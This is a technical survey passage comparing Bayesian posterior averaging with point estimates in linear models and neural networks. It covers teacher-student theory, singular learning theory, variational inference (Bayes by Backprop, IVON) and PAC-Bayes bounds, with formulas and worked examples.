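Saving half a measurement is trivial, but the saving grows with the number of unknowns. In a linear regression with 50 independent Gaussian inputs, 100 examples and a flat prior, uncertainty about the weights adds, on average, $50/49$ of the noise variance to the prediction for a new input. The expected loss is 0.51 nats for the plug-in prediction and about 0.35 for the averaged one. The plug-in prediction would need a little over 120 examples to match the averaged one. With 1,000 examples, the losses are nearly equal, at 0.0263 and 0.0257 nats.

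In this regression, though, the extra variance is similar for most new inputs, so keeping the point estimate and widening all its error bars by the same factor, tuned on held-out data, would recover most of the gain.

### Linear models keep the same best guess

In the one-weight example with an L2 penalty, averaging only widened the error bar. The same holds for a linear model with a Gaussian prior and any number of weights. Let $X$ be the matrix of training inputs, $y$ the vector of answers, $\sigma^2$ the noise variance and $\alpha$ the precision of the prior. The posterior is a Gaussian with mean $m$ and covariance $S$:

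$$m = (X^\top X + \sigma^2\alpha I)^{-1}X^\top y \qquad\qquad S = \sigma^2 (X^\top X + \sigma^2\alpha I)^{-1}$$

For a new input $x$, the predictive distribution has mean $x^\top m$ and variance $\sigma^2 + x^\top S x$. Because $m$ is also the L2-penalised estimate, averaging gives the same squared error as that estimate on every input. The term $x^\top S x$ is large when $x$ points in a direction that the training inputs hardly covered, so the error bars are wider for such inputs.

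Something similar happens in two-class problems. A linear classifier computes a score and converts it to a probability of "yes", with a score of zero giving 50%. Suppose the most probable weights give a score of 2, which the logistic function converts to 88%, and the posterior for the score is a Gaussian around 2 with standard deviation 3. Averaging over this posterior lowers the probability to about 72%, but the predicted class is still "yes". Averaging over a posterior that is symmetric around the most probable score never moves the probability across 50%. The Laplace approximation gives a linear classifier such a posterior, so it can improve the classifier's NLL and calibration but not its error rate.

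### Three rules and a vote

Averaging can lower the error rate when several settings remain plausible and none of them makes the best overall prediction. For example, suppose inputs fall into three groups of equal size, and the right answer is "yes" for one group and "no" for the other two. Three rules are equally likely to be true, and each gives "yes" for a different group.

A rule picked at random is correct on every input with probability one third. Otherwise it is wrong on two groups, the one where it wrongly gives "yes" and the one where it wrongly gives "no". The expected error is $\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{2}{3} = \frac{4}{9}$, or 44% of inputs. A majority vote gives "no" everywhere, because two of the three rules give "no" for any input. It is wrong on only one group, or 33% of inputs. No method that picks one rule can match the vote, because none of the three rules gives "no" everywhere.

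A single training example removes this advantage. If its answer is "yes", only one rule fits, and both methods make no further errors. If it is "no", two rules remain, and they disagree on two groups. Picking either rule has an expected error of one third. Averaging gives "yes" a 50% probability on those two groups, so its expected error is also one third. When only two settings remain and each gives definite answers, the vote can do no better than the more probable setting.

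### One draw against many

For squared error, averaging the outputs of several settings always does at least as well as using one of them at random. If the prior and the likelihood are correct, the size of the improvement depends on $V$, the posterior variance of the network's output for a new input. The true output then behaves like one more draw from the posterior, so its expected squared distance from the posterior mean is $V$. A single draw deviates from that mean independently and with the same variance, so its expected squared error is $2V$. An average of $s$ independent draws has an expected squared error of $V + V/s$.

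One draw therefore has twice the lowest possible error, ignoring noise in the answers. Averaging five draws brings the error within 20% of the lowest, ten within 10% and a hundred within 1%. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) checked this relation in simulated networks, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a computationally intensive method for sampling from the posterior. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) uses the relation as a shortcut, estimating the error of the full average as half the error of one draw.

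However, practitioners usually predict with trained weights rather than a random posterior draw. In the linear-Gaussian model, those optimised weights give the same prediction as the full average, so averaging may improve on a random draw by a factor of two without improving on a well-tuned point estimate.

### Tuned penalties against the lowest possible error

Theorists study this comparison by training a student on data labeled by a teacher, which is a network with random weights. The student is given the architecture, the noise level and the distribution of the teacher's weights, but not the weights themselves. Exact averaging over the posterior achieves the Bayes-optimal error, which is the lowest average error any method can reach under these conditions.

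*Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) analysed a teacher with no hidden layer, which labels each example by the sign of a weighted sum of its features. The features and the teacher's weights are Gaussian, the labels have no noise, and the number of features $d$ and the number of examples $n$ are both large, with a fixed ratio $\alpha = n/d$ (here not the strength of a penalty). Logistic regression with a tuned L2 penalty made only about one more mistake per 100,000 predictions than the Bayes-optimal classifier.

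For large $\alpha$, Aubin and colleagues also derived how fast each error falls:

| Method | Error rate | Approximate error at $\alpha = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal averaging | $0.4417/\alpha$ | 0.44% |
| Maximum-margin classifier | $0.500/\alpha$ | 0.50% |
| Ridge regression on the labels | $0.2405/\sqrt{\alpha}$ | 2.4% |

The maximum-margin classifier picks the boundary farthest from the nearest training points, and logistic regression approaches it as its penalty goes to zero. The maximum-margin classifier needs about 13% more examples than exact averaging to reach the same error. Ridge regression treats the labels +1 and −1 as numbers with Gaussian noise, which is the wrong likelihood for this problem. Exact averaging would need less than a fifth as many examples to match the error that ridge regression reaches with $\alpha = 100$. Changing the loss function, without averaging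 over weights, therefore recovers nearly all the accuracy that ridge regression loses.

Aubin and colleagues also used full knowledge of the teacher's distributions to construct a loss and a penalty whose minimum provably has the Bayes-optimal error. A single weight vector can therefore match the Bayes-optimal error rate on this problem, but they did not compare the quality of the predicted probabilities. They warn that logistic regression does very poorly when no linear boundary separates the classes.

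Cui, Zdeborová and Krzakala (2023), in *Optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width*, studied deep non-linear teachers whose layers are about as wide as the number of inputs, $d$. Such a teacher has on the order of $d^2$ weights, but the student sees a number of examples proportional only to $d$. In this regime, they found that ridge regression with a tuned penalty has exactly the Bayes-optimal squared error, so a student that averaged over all the weights of a network with the teacher's architecture could do no better than this linear fit.

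This happens because, with so few examples, the data carry usable information only about the linear part of the teacher's function. The rest acts like added noise, and the problem reduces to the linear-Gaussian model, where averaging and the L2 penalty give the same prediction. The best penalty strength equals the ratio of this effective noise to the linear signal. For classification, tuned logistic regression came within about 0.0001 of the Bayes-optimal error rate. Cui and colleagues derived these formulas partly from conjectures and a non-rigorous method from statistical physics, but their simulations closely matched the formulas.

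When the number of examples was closer to $d^2$, linear methods did much worse than a neural network. In simulations with 30 inputs and a teacher of 20 hidden units, a small network trained with Adam learned the target almost perfectly, with a squared error of about 0.00001. Kernel regression, which fits non-linear functions built from fixed features, had an error about a thousand times larger, and ridge regression did worse still. The network used a single setting of its weights. Its advantage came from learning features, and these simulations give no evidence that averaging over weights helped.

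### Networks that learn their own features

Barbier and colleagues studied the harder case of non-linear networks trained on about as many examples as they have weights. Below a threshold number of examples, the best possible student learns only a quadratic approximation of the teacher. Above the threshold, the student's hidden units start to align with the teacher's, and the error falls. They call this change specialisation.

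When the teacher's output weights were all equal or took only a few values, both Adam and HMC settled at the error of the unspecialised solution, and the number of steps they needed to escape grew exponentially with the number of inputs. The tests were inconclusive for Gaussian output weights. Where escape takes exponentially many steps, exact averaging has a large theoretical advantage that none of the tested algorithms, including HMC, could obtain in a reasonable time.

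A sampler stuck in the same place as Adam still has an advantage, but it is smaller and depends on the type of hidden unit. With ReLU units, the error of a network trained by Adam levelled off at about that of a single HMC draw, which is twice the error of the average over unspecialised solutions. With tanh units, Adam's error levelled off close to that of the average, so averaging would have improved predictions little. Barbier and colleagues suggest that this is because an unspecialised tanh network can learn only the linear part of the target, so it is again equivalent to a linear model.

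In the ReLU case, widening the network helped about as much as averaging. The teacher had 200 inputs and 100 hidden units, and the training set had 160,000 examples. A student with 500 hidden units, trained once with Adam, had about the same error as an average of five HMC draws from a network of the teacher's size. Barbier and colleagues suggest that the wide network in effect contains five draws and combines them through its output weights. A fair comparison between averaging and a point estimate should therefore allow the point estimate to use a larger network.

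The mathematics is clearer for networks whose hidden units square their inputs. *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* (2024) gives a formula for the Bayes-optimal error of such networks with one hidden layer, and *Fundamental Limits of Matrix Sensing* (2025) proves it. In *The Nuclear Route*, Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2025) derived the exact error of the corresponding point estimate, a wide network trained with an L2 penalty. They showed that the penalty also favours functions that a narrower network could represent. Once the network has at least as many hidden units as inputs, adding more does not change its error, provided the penalty is adjusted to match.

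The L2-trained network does not always reach the Bayes-optimal error, and Barbier and colleagues mention earlier work that found a gap for quadratic units. The gap seems limited, however. *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) shows, under some additional assumptions, that the error of a network with a tuned L2 penalty falls at the same rate as the Bayes-optimal error if the network is wide enough. When two errors fall as the same power of $n$, one method needs a constant multiple of the other's examples, however small the target error. The error falls more slowly if the network is too narrow or the penalty is too strong.

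### Counting the parameters that matter

These teacher–student results cover only particular architectures. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a more general formula for the error of Bayesian prediction in large samples. If $G_n$ is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the predictive distribution after $n$ examples, its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[G_n] = \frac{\lambda}{n} + \text{smaller terms}$$

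The constant $\lambda$ is called the learning coefficient. Roughly, the prior probability of weights within a KL divergence $\varepsilon$ of the truth shrinks like $\varepsilon^\lambda$ as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. A small $\lambda$ means a relatively large share of the prior lies close to the truth.

In a regular model, where every weight setting gives a different distribution and each weight has a measurable effect, $\lambda$ is half the number of weights $d$, which gives the $d/2n$ term of Amari and Murata. Neural networks are singular because many weight settings can give the same function, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that $\lambda$ is then at most $d/2$ and often smaller. For example, if a network has one hidden unit with output $a\tanh(bx)$ and the true output is zero, it fits perfectly whenever $a = 0$ or $b = 0$. Here $\lambda$ is 1/2, as in a regular model with one weight.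 If both true weights are non-zero, $\lambda$ is 1, as in a regular model with two. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) treats $\lambda$ as the proper count of effective parameters, which depends on the true distribution and the prior as well as the network.

The reduction can be large. *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (2026) gives an exact formula for $\lambda$ in networks with one input, one output and $H$ hidden units. A network with 100 tanh units has 200 weights, so a regular model of that size would have $\lambda = 100$, but the formula gives $\lambda = 5$ when the true output is zero. By the large-sample formula, Bayesian prediction would then come within 0.05 nats of the best score after about 100 examples instead of 2,000. A true output of zero is an extreme case, and 100 examples may be too few for the large-sample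 formula to be accurate.

Averaging over weights can predict better than a point estimate when fitting the model involves a search for features. Suppose a model can use any one of 100 unrelated features, with an adjustable coefficient, and none of them matters. Maximum likelihood selects the feature that happens to fit the noise best. Its expected loss is between seven and eight times as large as if the modeller had fixed the feature in advance, because the search through 100 candidates finds a strong accidental match. Averaging over the features and coefficients has a large-sample loss of only $1/(2n)$, the same as for a single fixed feature. Training a hidden layer involves a similar search, which plausibly explains why averaging can help in networks when it does not help in linear models. A well-tuned penalty would also avoid much of the extra loss, though, by shrinking the accidental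 coefficient towards zero.

The formula also applies only to exact Bayesian prediction. *Math for AI safety* cautions that it does not directly describe stochastic gradient descent, so a small $\lambda$ is not evidence that a network trained in the ordinary way generalises well or badly.

### When the assumptions are wrong

Averaging over the posterior is Bayes-optimal by definition when the teacher's weights come from the student's prior and the labels come from the student's likelihood. It is optimal only on average across teachers, so another method can do better on a particular one. Nobody knows the right prior for the weights of a network that reads medical scans, and there is evidence that the usual Gaussian priors are wrong for real data.

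Averaging can predict worse than choosing one setting when the model can't represent the truth. Suppose the true answer in the three-rules example is "yes" for every input, though no rule gives that answer everywhere. Each rule is then right on a third of the inputs, but the majority vote is "no" for every input and so is always wrong. *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)* (2024) explains that singular learning theory can be extended to such cases. The theory then measures error relative to the closest distribution the model can represent, and converging to that distribution quickly helps little if it predicts poorly.

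Some mistakes in the prior do no harm. Barbier and colleagues found that before specialisation, the student's error depends on the variance of the teacher's hidden weights but not on the shape of their distribution. HMC with a Gaussian prior behaved the same way when the teacher's hidden weights were all +1 or −1. Their theory also predicted the error reasonably well when the inputs were images of handwritten digits, except with the smallest training sets. But a random network still generated the labels, so the test did not cover cases where the true relation between image and label is unlike anything the prior favours.

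The scale of the prior matters more. Coulson and Wells (2026), in *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks*, returned to the problem of estimating Gaussian means, now with $p$ unknown means and one noisy measurement of each. Using the measurements themselves as estimates gives an expected total squared error of $p$, whatever the true means are. Coulson and Wells used the outputs of a deep ReLU network with random Gaussian weights of fixed variance as their prior, and estimated the means by averaging over the posterior.

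Averaging shrinks the estimates, as an L2 penalty does, and helps when the true means are small. Coulson and Wells proved that when the true means are large enough, the averaged estimate is worse than the raw measurements, because the prior gives large values too little probability and so shrinks the estimate too much. With a deeper network, the same problem appears at larger means. In simulations with five means and a three-layer network, the error was below 5 near zero and noticeably above 5 for large means. With 50 or 100 means, the excess was much smaller relative to the total error.

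As a remedy, Coulson and Wells propose treating the overall scale of the network's output as unknown and giving it its own heavy-tailed prior. With this prior and at least five means, the expected squared error of the averaged estimate never exceeds that of the raw measurements. They proved a matching result for predictive distributions under KL loss, where averaging with the new prior never does worse than the flat-prior prediction in Aitchison's comparison.

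## Variational inference and how it regularises

Variational inference avoids the integrals that exact averaging requires by replacing the posterior with a simple distribution $q(w)$, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight. Gradient descent adjusts the means and spreads of these Gaussians. The objective also acts as a penalty on the weights, which could help on a small dataset even if the user then predicts with the means alone.

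### The evidence lower bound

Training looks for the $q$ with the smallest KL divergence to the posterior. Nobody can compute that divergence directly, because it contains the unknown posterior. Substituting Bayes' rule and rearranging gives

$$\log P(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log P(D \mid w)] - \mathrm{KL}[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)]}_{\text{ELBO}} + \mathrm{KL}[q(w)\,\|\,p(w \mid D)]$$

The ELBO, or evidence lower bound, is the average log-likelihood under $q$ minus the KL divergence of $q$ from the prior. The log marginal likelihood equals the ELBO plus the KL divergence of $q$ from the posterior. A KL divergence is never negative, so the ELBO can't exceed the log marginal likelihood. The log marginal likelihood doesn't depend on $q$, so changing $q$ to raise the ELBO lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount, as *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*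 (Kingma, Salimans and Welling, 2015) points out.

Without the KL term, $q$ would shrink to a spike at the maximum-likelihood weights. For one weight with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the KL term is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\mu^2}{s^2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{s^2} - 1 - \ln\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}\right]$$

If $\mu = s = 1$, the KL penalty is 2.31 nats for a spread of 0.1 and 4.61 nats for a spread of 0.01. Each extra decimal digit of precision adds about 2.3 nats, so optimising the objective makes a weight more precise only if this improves the fit to the data by at least that much.

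Hinton and van Camp arrived at this objective in 1993 through data compression. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the training inputs, and the sender has to transmit the targets. She can send a network's weights followed by corrections to its predictions. With an efficient code based on the prior, a weight setting $w$ takes $-\log p(w)$ nats and the corrections take $-\log P(D \mid w)$. She can also sample $w$ from $q$, using part of some other message as the source of randomness. Once the receiver has worked out $q$, he can recover that part of the message, which saves $-\log q(w)$ nats. The average net message length is the KL divergence of $q$ from the prior plus the expected length of the corrections, which equals the negative ELBO.

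This scheme discourages overfitting because a network that memorises noise needs precise weights, which take longer to describe, and memorising is worthwhile only if it shortens the corrections by more than that added length. Hinton and van Camp worked with little data from the start. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) report in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* that Hinton and van Camp's networks had hundreds of inputs and four hidden units, and were trained on several hundred labelled examples. Graves applied the idea to recurrent networks in 2011, using a biased estimate of the gradient. Blundell and colleagues removed the bias in 2015 with Bayes by Backprop.

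### One step of Bayes by Backprop

The algorithm stores two numbers for each weight, a mean $\mu$ and a parameter $\rho$ that sets the spread through $\sigma = \log(1 + e^{\rho})$. This formula keeps $\sigma$ positive whatever value $\rho$ takes. For a sampled weight setting $w$, the cost is

$$f(w, \mu, \rho) = \log q(w \mid \mu, \rho) - \log p(w) - \log P(D \mid w)$$

and its average over $q$ is minus the ELBO. One training step goes as follows:

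1. Draw a random number $\varepsilon$ from a standard Gaussian for each weight.
2. Set $w = \mu + \log(1 + e^{\rho})\,\varepsilon$.
3. Run the network with these weights and backpropagate to get $\partial f/\partial w$.
4. Move $\mu$ and $\rho$ a small step against their gradients:

$$\Delta_\mu = \frac{\partial f}{\partial w} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \mu} \qquad\qquad \Delta_\rho = \frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1 + e^{-\rho}} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \rho}$$

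All the randomness is in $\varepsilon$, so $w$ is a smooth function of $\mu$ and $\rho$ and the chain rule applies. Both updates reuse the gradient that ordinary training computes. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) say in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* that this takes at most twice the computation of standard backpropagation.

The one-weight model from the discussion of L2 penalties shows how noisy a step can be. Its two examples average 2, and the noise and prior both have variance one, so the exact posterior has mean 1.33 and standard deviation 0.58. Training starts from $\mu = 0$ and $\rho = 0$, which makes the spread 0.69, and uses a step size of 0.1.

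| Noise drawn | Sampled weight | New mean | New spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| −1 | −0.69 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

Both draws move the mean towards 1.33. The first widens the spread, which should narrow, but the second narrows it by more, so the average update over many draws is in the right direction. A network does this with thousands or millions of random numbers at once, and the noise in the gradient then becomes a serious obstacle.

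### The prior, and the weight of the KL term

Because the algorithm samples the cost, it doesn't need a formula for the KL divergence and works with any prior whose density it can evaluate. Blundell and colleagues used a mixture of two zero-centred Gaussians with the same parameters for every weight:

$$p(w) = \prod_j \left[\pi\,\mathcal{N}(w_j \mid 0, \sigma_1^2) + (1-\pi)\,\mathcal{N}(w_j \mid 0, \sigma_2^2)\right]$$

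Here $\sigma_1$ is larger than $\sigma_2$, and $\sigma_2$ is much smaller than one. The narrow Gaussian keeps most weights near zero, and the wide one allows a few large weights. Suppose $\pi$ is one half, $\sigma_1$ is 1 and $\sigma_2$ is 0.1. The slope of $-\log p(w)$, which pulls a weight towards zero, is about 8.6 at a weight of 0.1 and only 0.5 at a weight of 0.5. An L2 penalty would pull the larger weight five times as hard as the smaller one. The mixture is closer to the L1 penalty, which also shrinks large weights proportionally less than small ones.

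The mixture adds three settings, $\pi$, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. Blundell and colleagues chose them by cross-validation where possible, after finding that fitting them by gradient descent on the ELBO made results worse. They explain that the prior adapts much faster than the posterior because it has far fewer parameters. Early in training it fits the poor initial weights, and the ELBO then penalises the weights for moving away from those values. Training converges slowly or gets stuck. The marginal-likelihood methods of MacKay and of Immer and colleagues also choose the prior from the training data, but only after the weights have had time to fit. Someone with 100 examples who follows the cross-validation advice has to set some of them aside, which the evidence framework was meant to avoid.

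Training on minibatches (small random portions of the data) raises the question of how much of the KL term to include in each step. Graves divided it equally, so each of $M$ minibatches received $1/M$ of it. Blundell and colleagues gave minibatch $i$ a share of

$$\pi_i = \frac{2^{M-i}}{2^M - 1}$$

With ten minibatches, the first gets half of the KL term, the second a quarter and the last about 0.1%. The shares add up to one over a full pass through the data. Blundell and colleagues found that this worked well, and reasoned that the prior should dominate before the data have changed the weights much. On a very small dataset the weighting hardly matters, because there may be only one or two minibatches.

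A mistake in the overall scale matters far more. A program that minimises the average loss per example must divide the KL term by $n$. Without that division, the KL term is $n$ times too strong, whereas the weight-decay mistake described earlier makes the prior too weak on small datasets.

### Reducing the noise in the gradient

Kingma and colleagues traced much of the gradient noise to the use of one random weight setting for a whole minibatch. Let $L_i$ be the log-likelihood of example $i$ under the sampled weights. For a dataset of $n$ examples and a minibatch of size $B$, the estimated total log-likelihood has variance

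$$n^2\left(\frac{1}{B}\mathrm{Var}[L_i] + \frac{B-1}{B}\,\mathrm{Cov}[L_i, L_j]\right)$$

The first term shrinks as the minibatch grows, but the second does not, because an unlucky draw of the weights affects every example in the minibatch.

Drawing separate weights for each example would remove the covariance, but a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs would then need a million random numbers per example. Kingma and colleagues avoid this with the local reparameterisation trick. If the weights into a unit are independent Gaussians, the unit's total input is also Gaussian. For inputs $a_i$ and weights with means $\mu_{ij}$ and variances $\sigma_{ij}^2$, unit $j$ receives an input with

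$$\text{mean } \sum_i a_i\,\mu_{ij} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{variance } \sum_i a_i^2\,\sigma_{ij}^2$$

The algorithm samples that input directly, which takes 1,000 random numbers per example instead of a million.

They measured the gradient variance in a network that classified handwritten digits, with minibatches of 1,000 examples. These are the results for the top layer.

| Sampling method | Variance after 10 epochs | Variance after 100 epochs |
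|---|---|---|
| One weight setting per minibatch | 49,000 | 4,300 |
| Separate weights per example | 14,000 | 2,600 |
| Local reparameterisation | 7,800 | 1,200 |
| No weight noise | 2,800 | 59 |

The local reparameterisation trick cut the variance of the gradient by a factor of six early in training and by between three and four later. An epoch took 7.4 seconds, compared with 1,635 seconds when sampling separate weights for each example. But after 100 epochs the variance was still about 20 times the variance without weight noise. Poor results from variational inference can therefore come from noisy optimisation as well as from a poor objective.

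### What the objective adds to an L2 penalty

To see how the ELBO regularises, write $L(w)$ for the total data loss, $-\log P(D \mid w)$, and expand it to second order around the means. The noise has mean zero, so the first-order terms average out. The noise in different weights is independent, so the cross terms do too. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[L(w)] \approx L(\mu) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \sigma_i^2 H_{ii}$$

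where $H_{ii}$ is the curvature of the total loss with respect to weight $i$. Adding the KL divergence from a Gaussian prior with variance $s^2$ gives the full cost, up to a constant:

$$L(\mu) + \frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_i \mu_i^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i\left[\sigma_i^2\left(H_{ii} + \frac{1}{s^2}\right) - \ln \sigma_i^2\right]$$

The first two terms are the ordinary loss with an L2 penalty of strength $\alpha = 1/s^2$ on the means. The spreads appear only in the last sum. For one weight, setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma^2$ to zero gives

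$$\frac{1}{2}\left(H + \frac{1}{s^2}\right) - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2} = 0 \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{H + 1/s^2}$$

Without data, $H$ is zero and the spread equals the prior's. Because the loss is a sum over examples, $H$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples, and the spread shrinks. In the one-weight example with two data points, $H = 2$ and $s = 1$, so the variance is one third, which matches the exact posterior. A weight that barely affects the fit keeps a spread close to the prior's however many examples there are. In a network with far more weights than examples, most weights may be like this, and their combined noise can cause underfitting.

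Substituting the best spread back into the cost leaves

$$L(\mu) + \frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_i \mu_i^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \ln\left(1 + s^2 H_{ii}\right)$$

Besides the L2 penalty, the variational objective penalises the logarithm of the curvature. MacKay's Occam factor contains almost the same term, but uses the whole curvature matrix instead of only its diagonal. MacKay used this term to choose the penalty strength, whereas here it also influences the weights.

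### When this favours flat minima

The curvature penalty moves the means only if the curvature depends on the weights. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, the curvature depends on the inputs but not on the weights. The last sum is then constant, so the best means are exactly the L2-penalised weights, as with exact averaging. But in a network that computes $w_2 w_1 x$, the curvature with respect to $w_1$ is proportional to $w_2^2$, so training can reduce it by moving to a different solution.

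Suppose a loss has two minima at equal distance from zero, one with curvature 100 and one with curvature 1, and $s = 1$. The penalty is 2.31 nats at the sharp minimum and 0.35 at the flat one, a difference of 1.96. If the dataset has 20 examples and the flat minimum fits each of them worse by 0.01 nats, it fits the whole dataset worse by only 0.2 nats, so its total of misfit and penalty is lower. With 2,000 examples, it fits worse by 20 nats. Both curvatures are also 100 times larger, but the difference in penalty rises only to 2.30 nats, so the sharp minimum has the lower total. The preference for flat minima therefore has the most influence when data are scarce.

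The second-order expansion is least reliable when there are few examples, because the spreads are then wide and the loss can change shape within them. The exact condition for the best spread has the same form as the approximate one, but with $H$ replaced by its average over $q$. Whether a narrow valley counts as flat or sharp therefore depends on the average curvature over the region the noise reaches.

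The training procedure can have an effect of its own. Ghosh, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability*, started from the known result that gradient descent with step size $\eta$ becomes unstable on a quadratic loss if the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$. They then added Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the weights and averaged the gradient over $K$ draws. For a quadratic loss with a single weight at distance $m$ from the minimum, their condition for the expected loss to fall is equivalent to

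$$H < \frac{2}{\eta}\cdot\frac{m^2}{m^2 + \sigma^2/K}$$

If the noise variance $\sigma^2/K$ equals the squared distance $m^2$, the permitted curvature is half what it would be without noise. On a quadratic loss, a step size that breaks the condition makes training unstable. In a neural network, the instability tends to push the weights into flatter regions until the largest curvature hovers near the limit. Ghosh and colleagues observed this in a multilayer perceptron, a ResNet-20 (a convolutional network) and a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. More noise and fewer draws led to flatter solutions, which had higher test accuracy.

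Their main analysis kept the spread fixed and learned only the means. Adding noise of constant size to the weights of a point estimate during training gives the same benefit. They saw similar behaviour with learned spreads, but the result is better evidence for weight noise than for learning how uncertain each weight is.

### IVON

For years these methods were slower than ordinary training and less accurate on large networks. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, report that IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton) matches or outperforms Adam when training the language model GPT-2 and ResNets from scratch, with nearly the same amount of computation. IVON uses the formula derived above for the spread and estimates the curvature during training.

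It stores a mean $\mu$ and a running curvature $h$ for each weight. Here $h$ is the curvature of the average loss per example, $c$ is the weight decay and $N$ is a setting called the effective sample size. At step $t$ the algorithm does the following:

1. Sample $w = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$ and compute the gradient $\hat g$ of a minibatch's average loss at $w$.
2. Estimate the curvature as $\hat h = \hat g\,\varepsilon/\sigma$.
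3. Update the running curvature. A plain running average would change $h$ by $d = (1-\beta_2)(\hat h - h)$, and IVON adds a correction:
$$h \leftarrow h + d + \frac{d^2}{2(h + c)}$$
4. Update the running gradient, $g \leftarrow \beta_1 g + (1-\beta_1)\hat g$, and divide it by $1 - \beta_1^t$ to get $\bar g$, which corrects for starting at zero.
5. Move the mean: $\mu \leftarrow \mu - \eta\,(\bar g + c\mu)/(h + c)$.
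6. Reset the spread: $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{N(h + c)}$.

The estimate in the second step works because the slope of an upward-curving loss is greater to the right of the mean than to the left. Multiplying the slope by the noise that produced it therefore gives a positive number on average, and dividing by $\sigma$ gives the average curvature. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026), an earlier method called VON needed a separate calculation for every example, while IVON needs only one multiplication per weight.

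Single estimates are very noisy and can be negative, which would make the variance negative. The correction in the third step prevents this. If $u$ is the old value of $h + c$, the new value is $(u^2 + (u + d)^2)/2u$, which is at least half of $u$ whatever the estimate.

With $N = n$, the last step is the same as $\sigma^2 = 1/(H + 1/s^2)$, because $nh$ is the curvature of the total loss, $H$, and $nc$ is the precision of the prior, $1/s^2$. The weight decay is therefore a real prior, unlike weight decay in AdamW. IVON divides the gradient and the penalty by the same number, so the means settle where the average gradient over the noise balances an L2 penalty.

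*Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (2025) compares IVON with RMSprop, a close relative of Adam. The two algorithms have nearly the same structure, except that RMSprop uses squared gradients in place of the curvature estimate and divides by their square root. In the paper's tests on GPT-2 and on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, IVON took almost the same time as AdamW and reached slightly better accuracy. These tests used large datasets, so they show that variational inference is now practical, but not that it reduces the number of examples needed.

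$N$ is usually the size of the training set, $n$. For very small datasets, however, Chen (2026), in *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference*, recommends a much larger value to stabilise training and improve performance. Chen fine-tuned an audio language model on about 8,100 questions with $N = 10^7$ and no weight decay. This counts every example more than 1,200 times and makes each spread about 35 times narrower than $N = n$ would for the same curvature. The model was better calibrated than one trained with AdamW, but $q$ was much too narrow to approximate the true posterior. The recommendation therefore departs from the theory on small datasets, where a Bayesian approach should help most. With so large an $N$, the KL term has little influence, and training is close to fitting a point estimate with a little weight noise.

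Two later variants of IVON address noise in the gradients. *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) combines IVON with a variance-reduction technique that corrects each minibatch gradient using information from an earlier reference point. The resulting algorithm, IVON-PoCo, performed better than the alternatives by the end of training. In *DP-IVON-GRADSQ*, Jamoussi, Dridi and colleagues (2026) adapted IVON to differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the trained model. Private training adds noise to the gradients, and IVON's curvature estimate would multiply that noise by the sampling noise. Jamoussi and colleagues therefore replaced the estimate with squared gradients minus the known variance of the privacy noise. On CIFAR-10, the method was competitive with private versions of ordinary optimisers under weak to moderate privacy, but did worse under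 strong privacy.

### Error guarantees from the same KL term

The Bayesian case for the ELBO depends on the prior and the likelihood being reasonable. PAC-Bayes theory supports a similar objective without assuming that the prior is right. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Let $L(q)$ now be the expected error rate on new examples of a classifier that draws fresh weights from $q$ for every prediction, and $\hat L(q)$ its error rate on the $n$ training examples. One standard form of the bound is

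$$L(q) \le \hat L(q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p] + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The bound holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the random choice of training set, provided the examples are independent draws from one distribution and the modeller chose the prior $p$ without looking at them. It holds for every $q$ at once, so the modeller can train $q$ on the data and still use the bound. The bound is still valid if the prior is bad, but it will be loose.

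The negative ELBO divided by $n$ is the average NLL plus $\mathrm{KL}/n$. The PAC-Bayes bound also balances the training error against $\mathrm{KL}/n$, but with the ratio inside a square root. A tighter version of the bound drops the square root when the training error is close to zero, so it resembles the ELBO more closely. However, the PAC-Bayes theory requires a loss with a fixed range, which the NLL does not have. It also does not require $q$ to approximate the Bayesian posterior, so a $q$ far from the posterior can have an excellent bound.

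Dziugaite and Roy used this theory to get informative bounds for networks with many more weights than examples. They trained networks to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using 55,000 MNIST images. They first trained each network normally, then adjusted a mean and a spread for every weight to minimise the bound. They centred the prior on the random initial weights rather than on zero, because trained weights are usually closer to their initial values.

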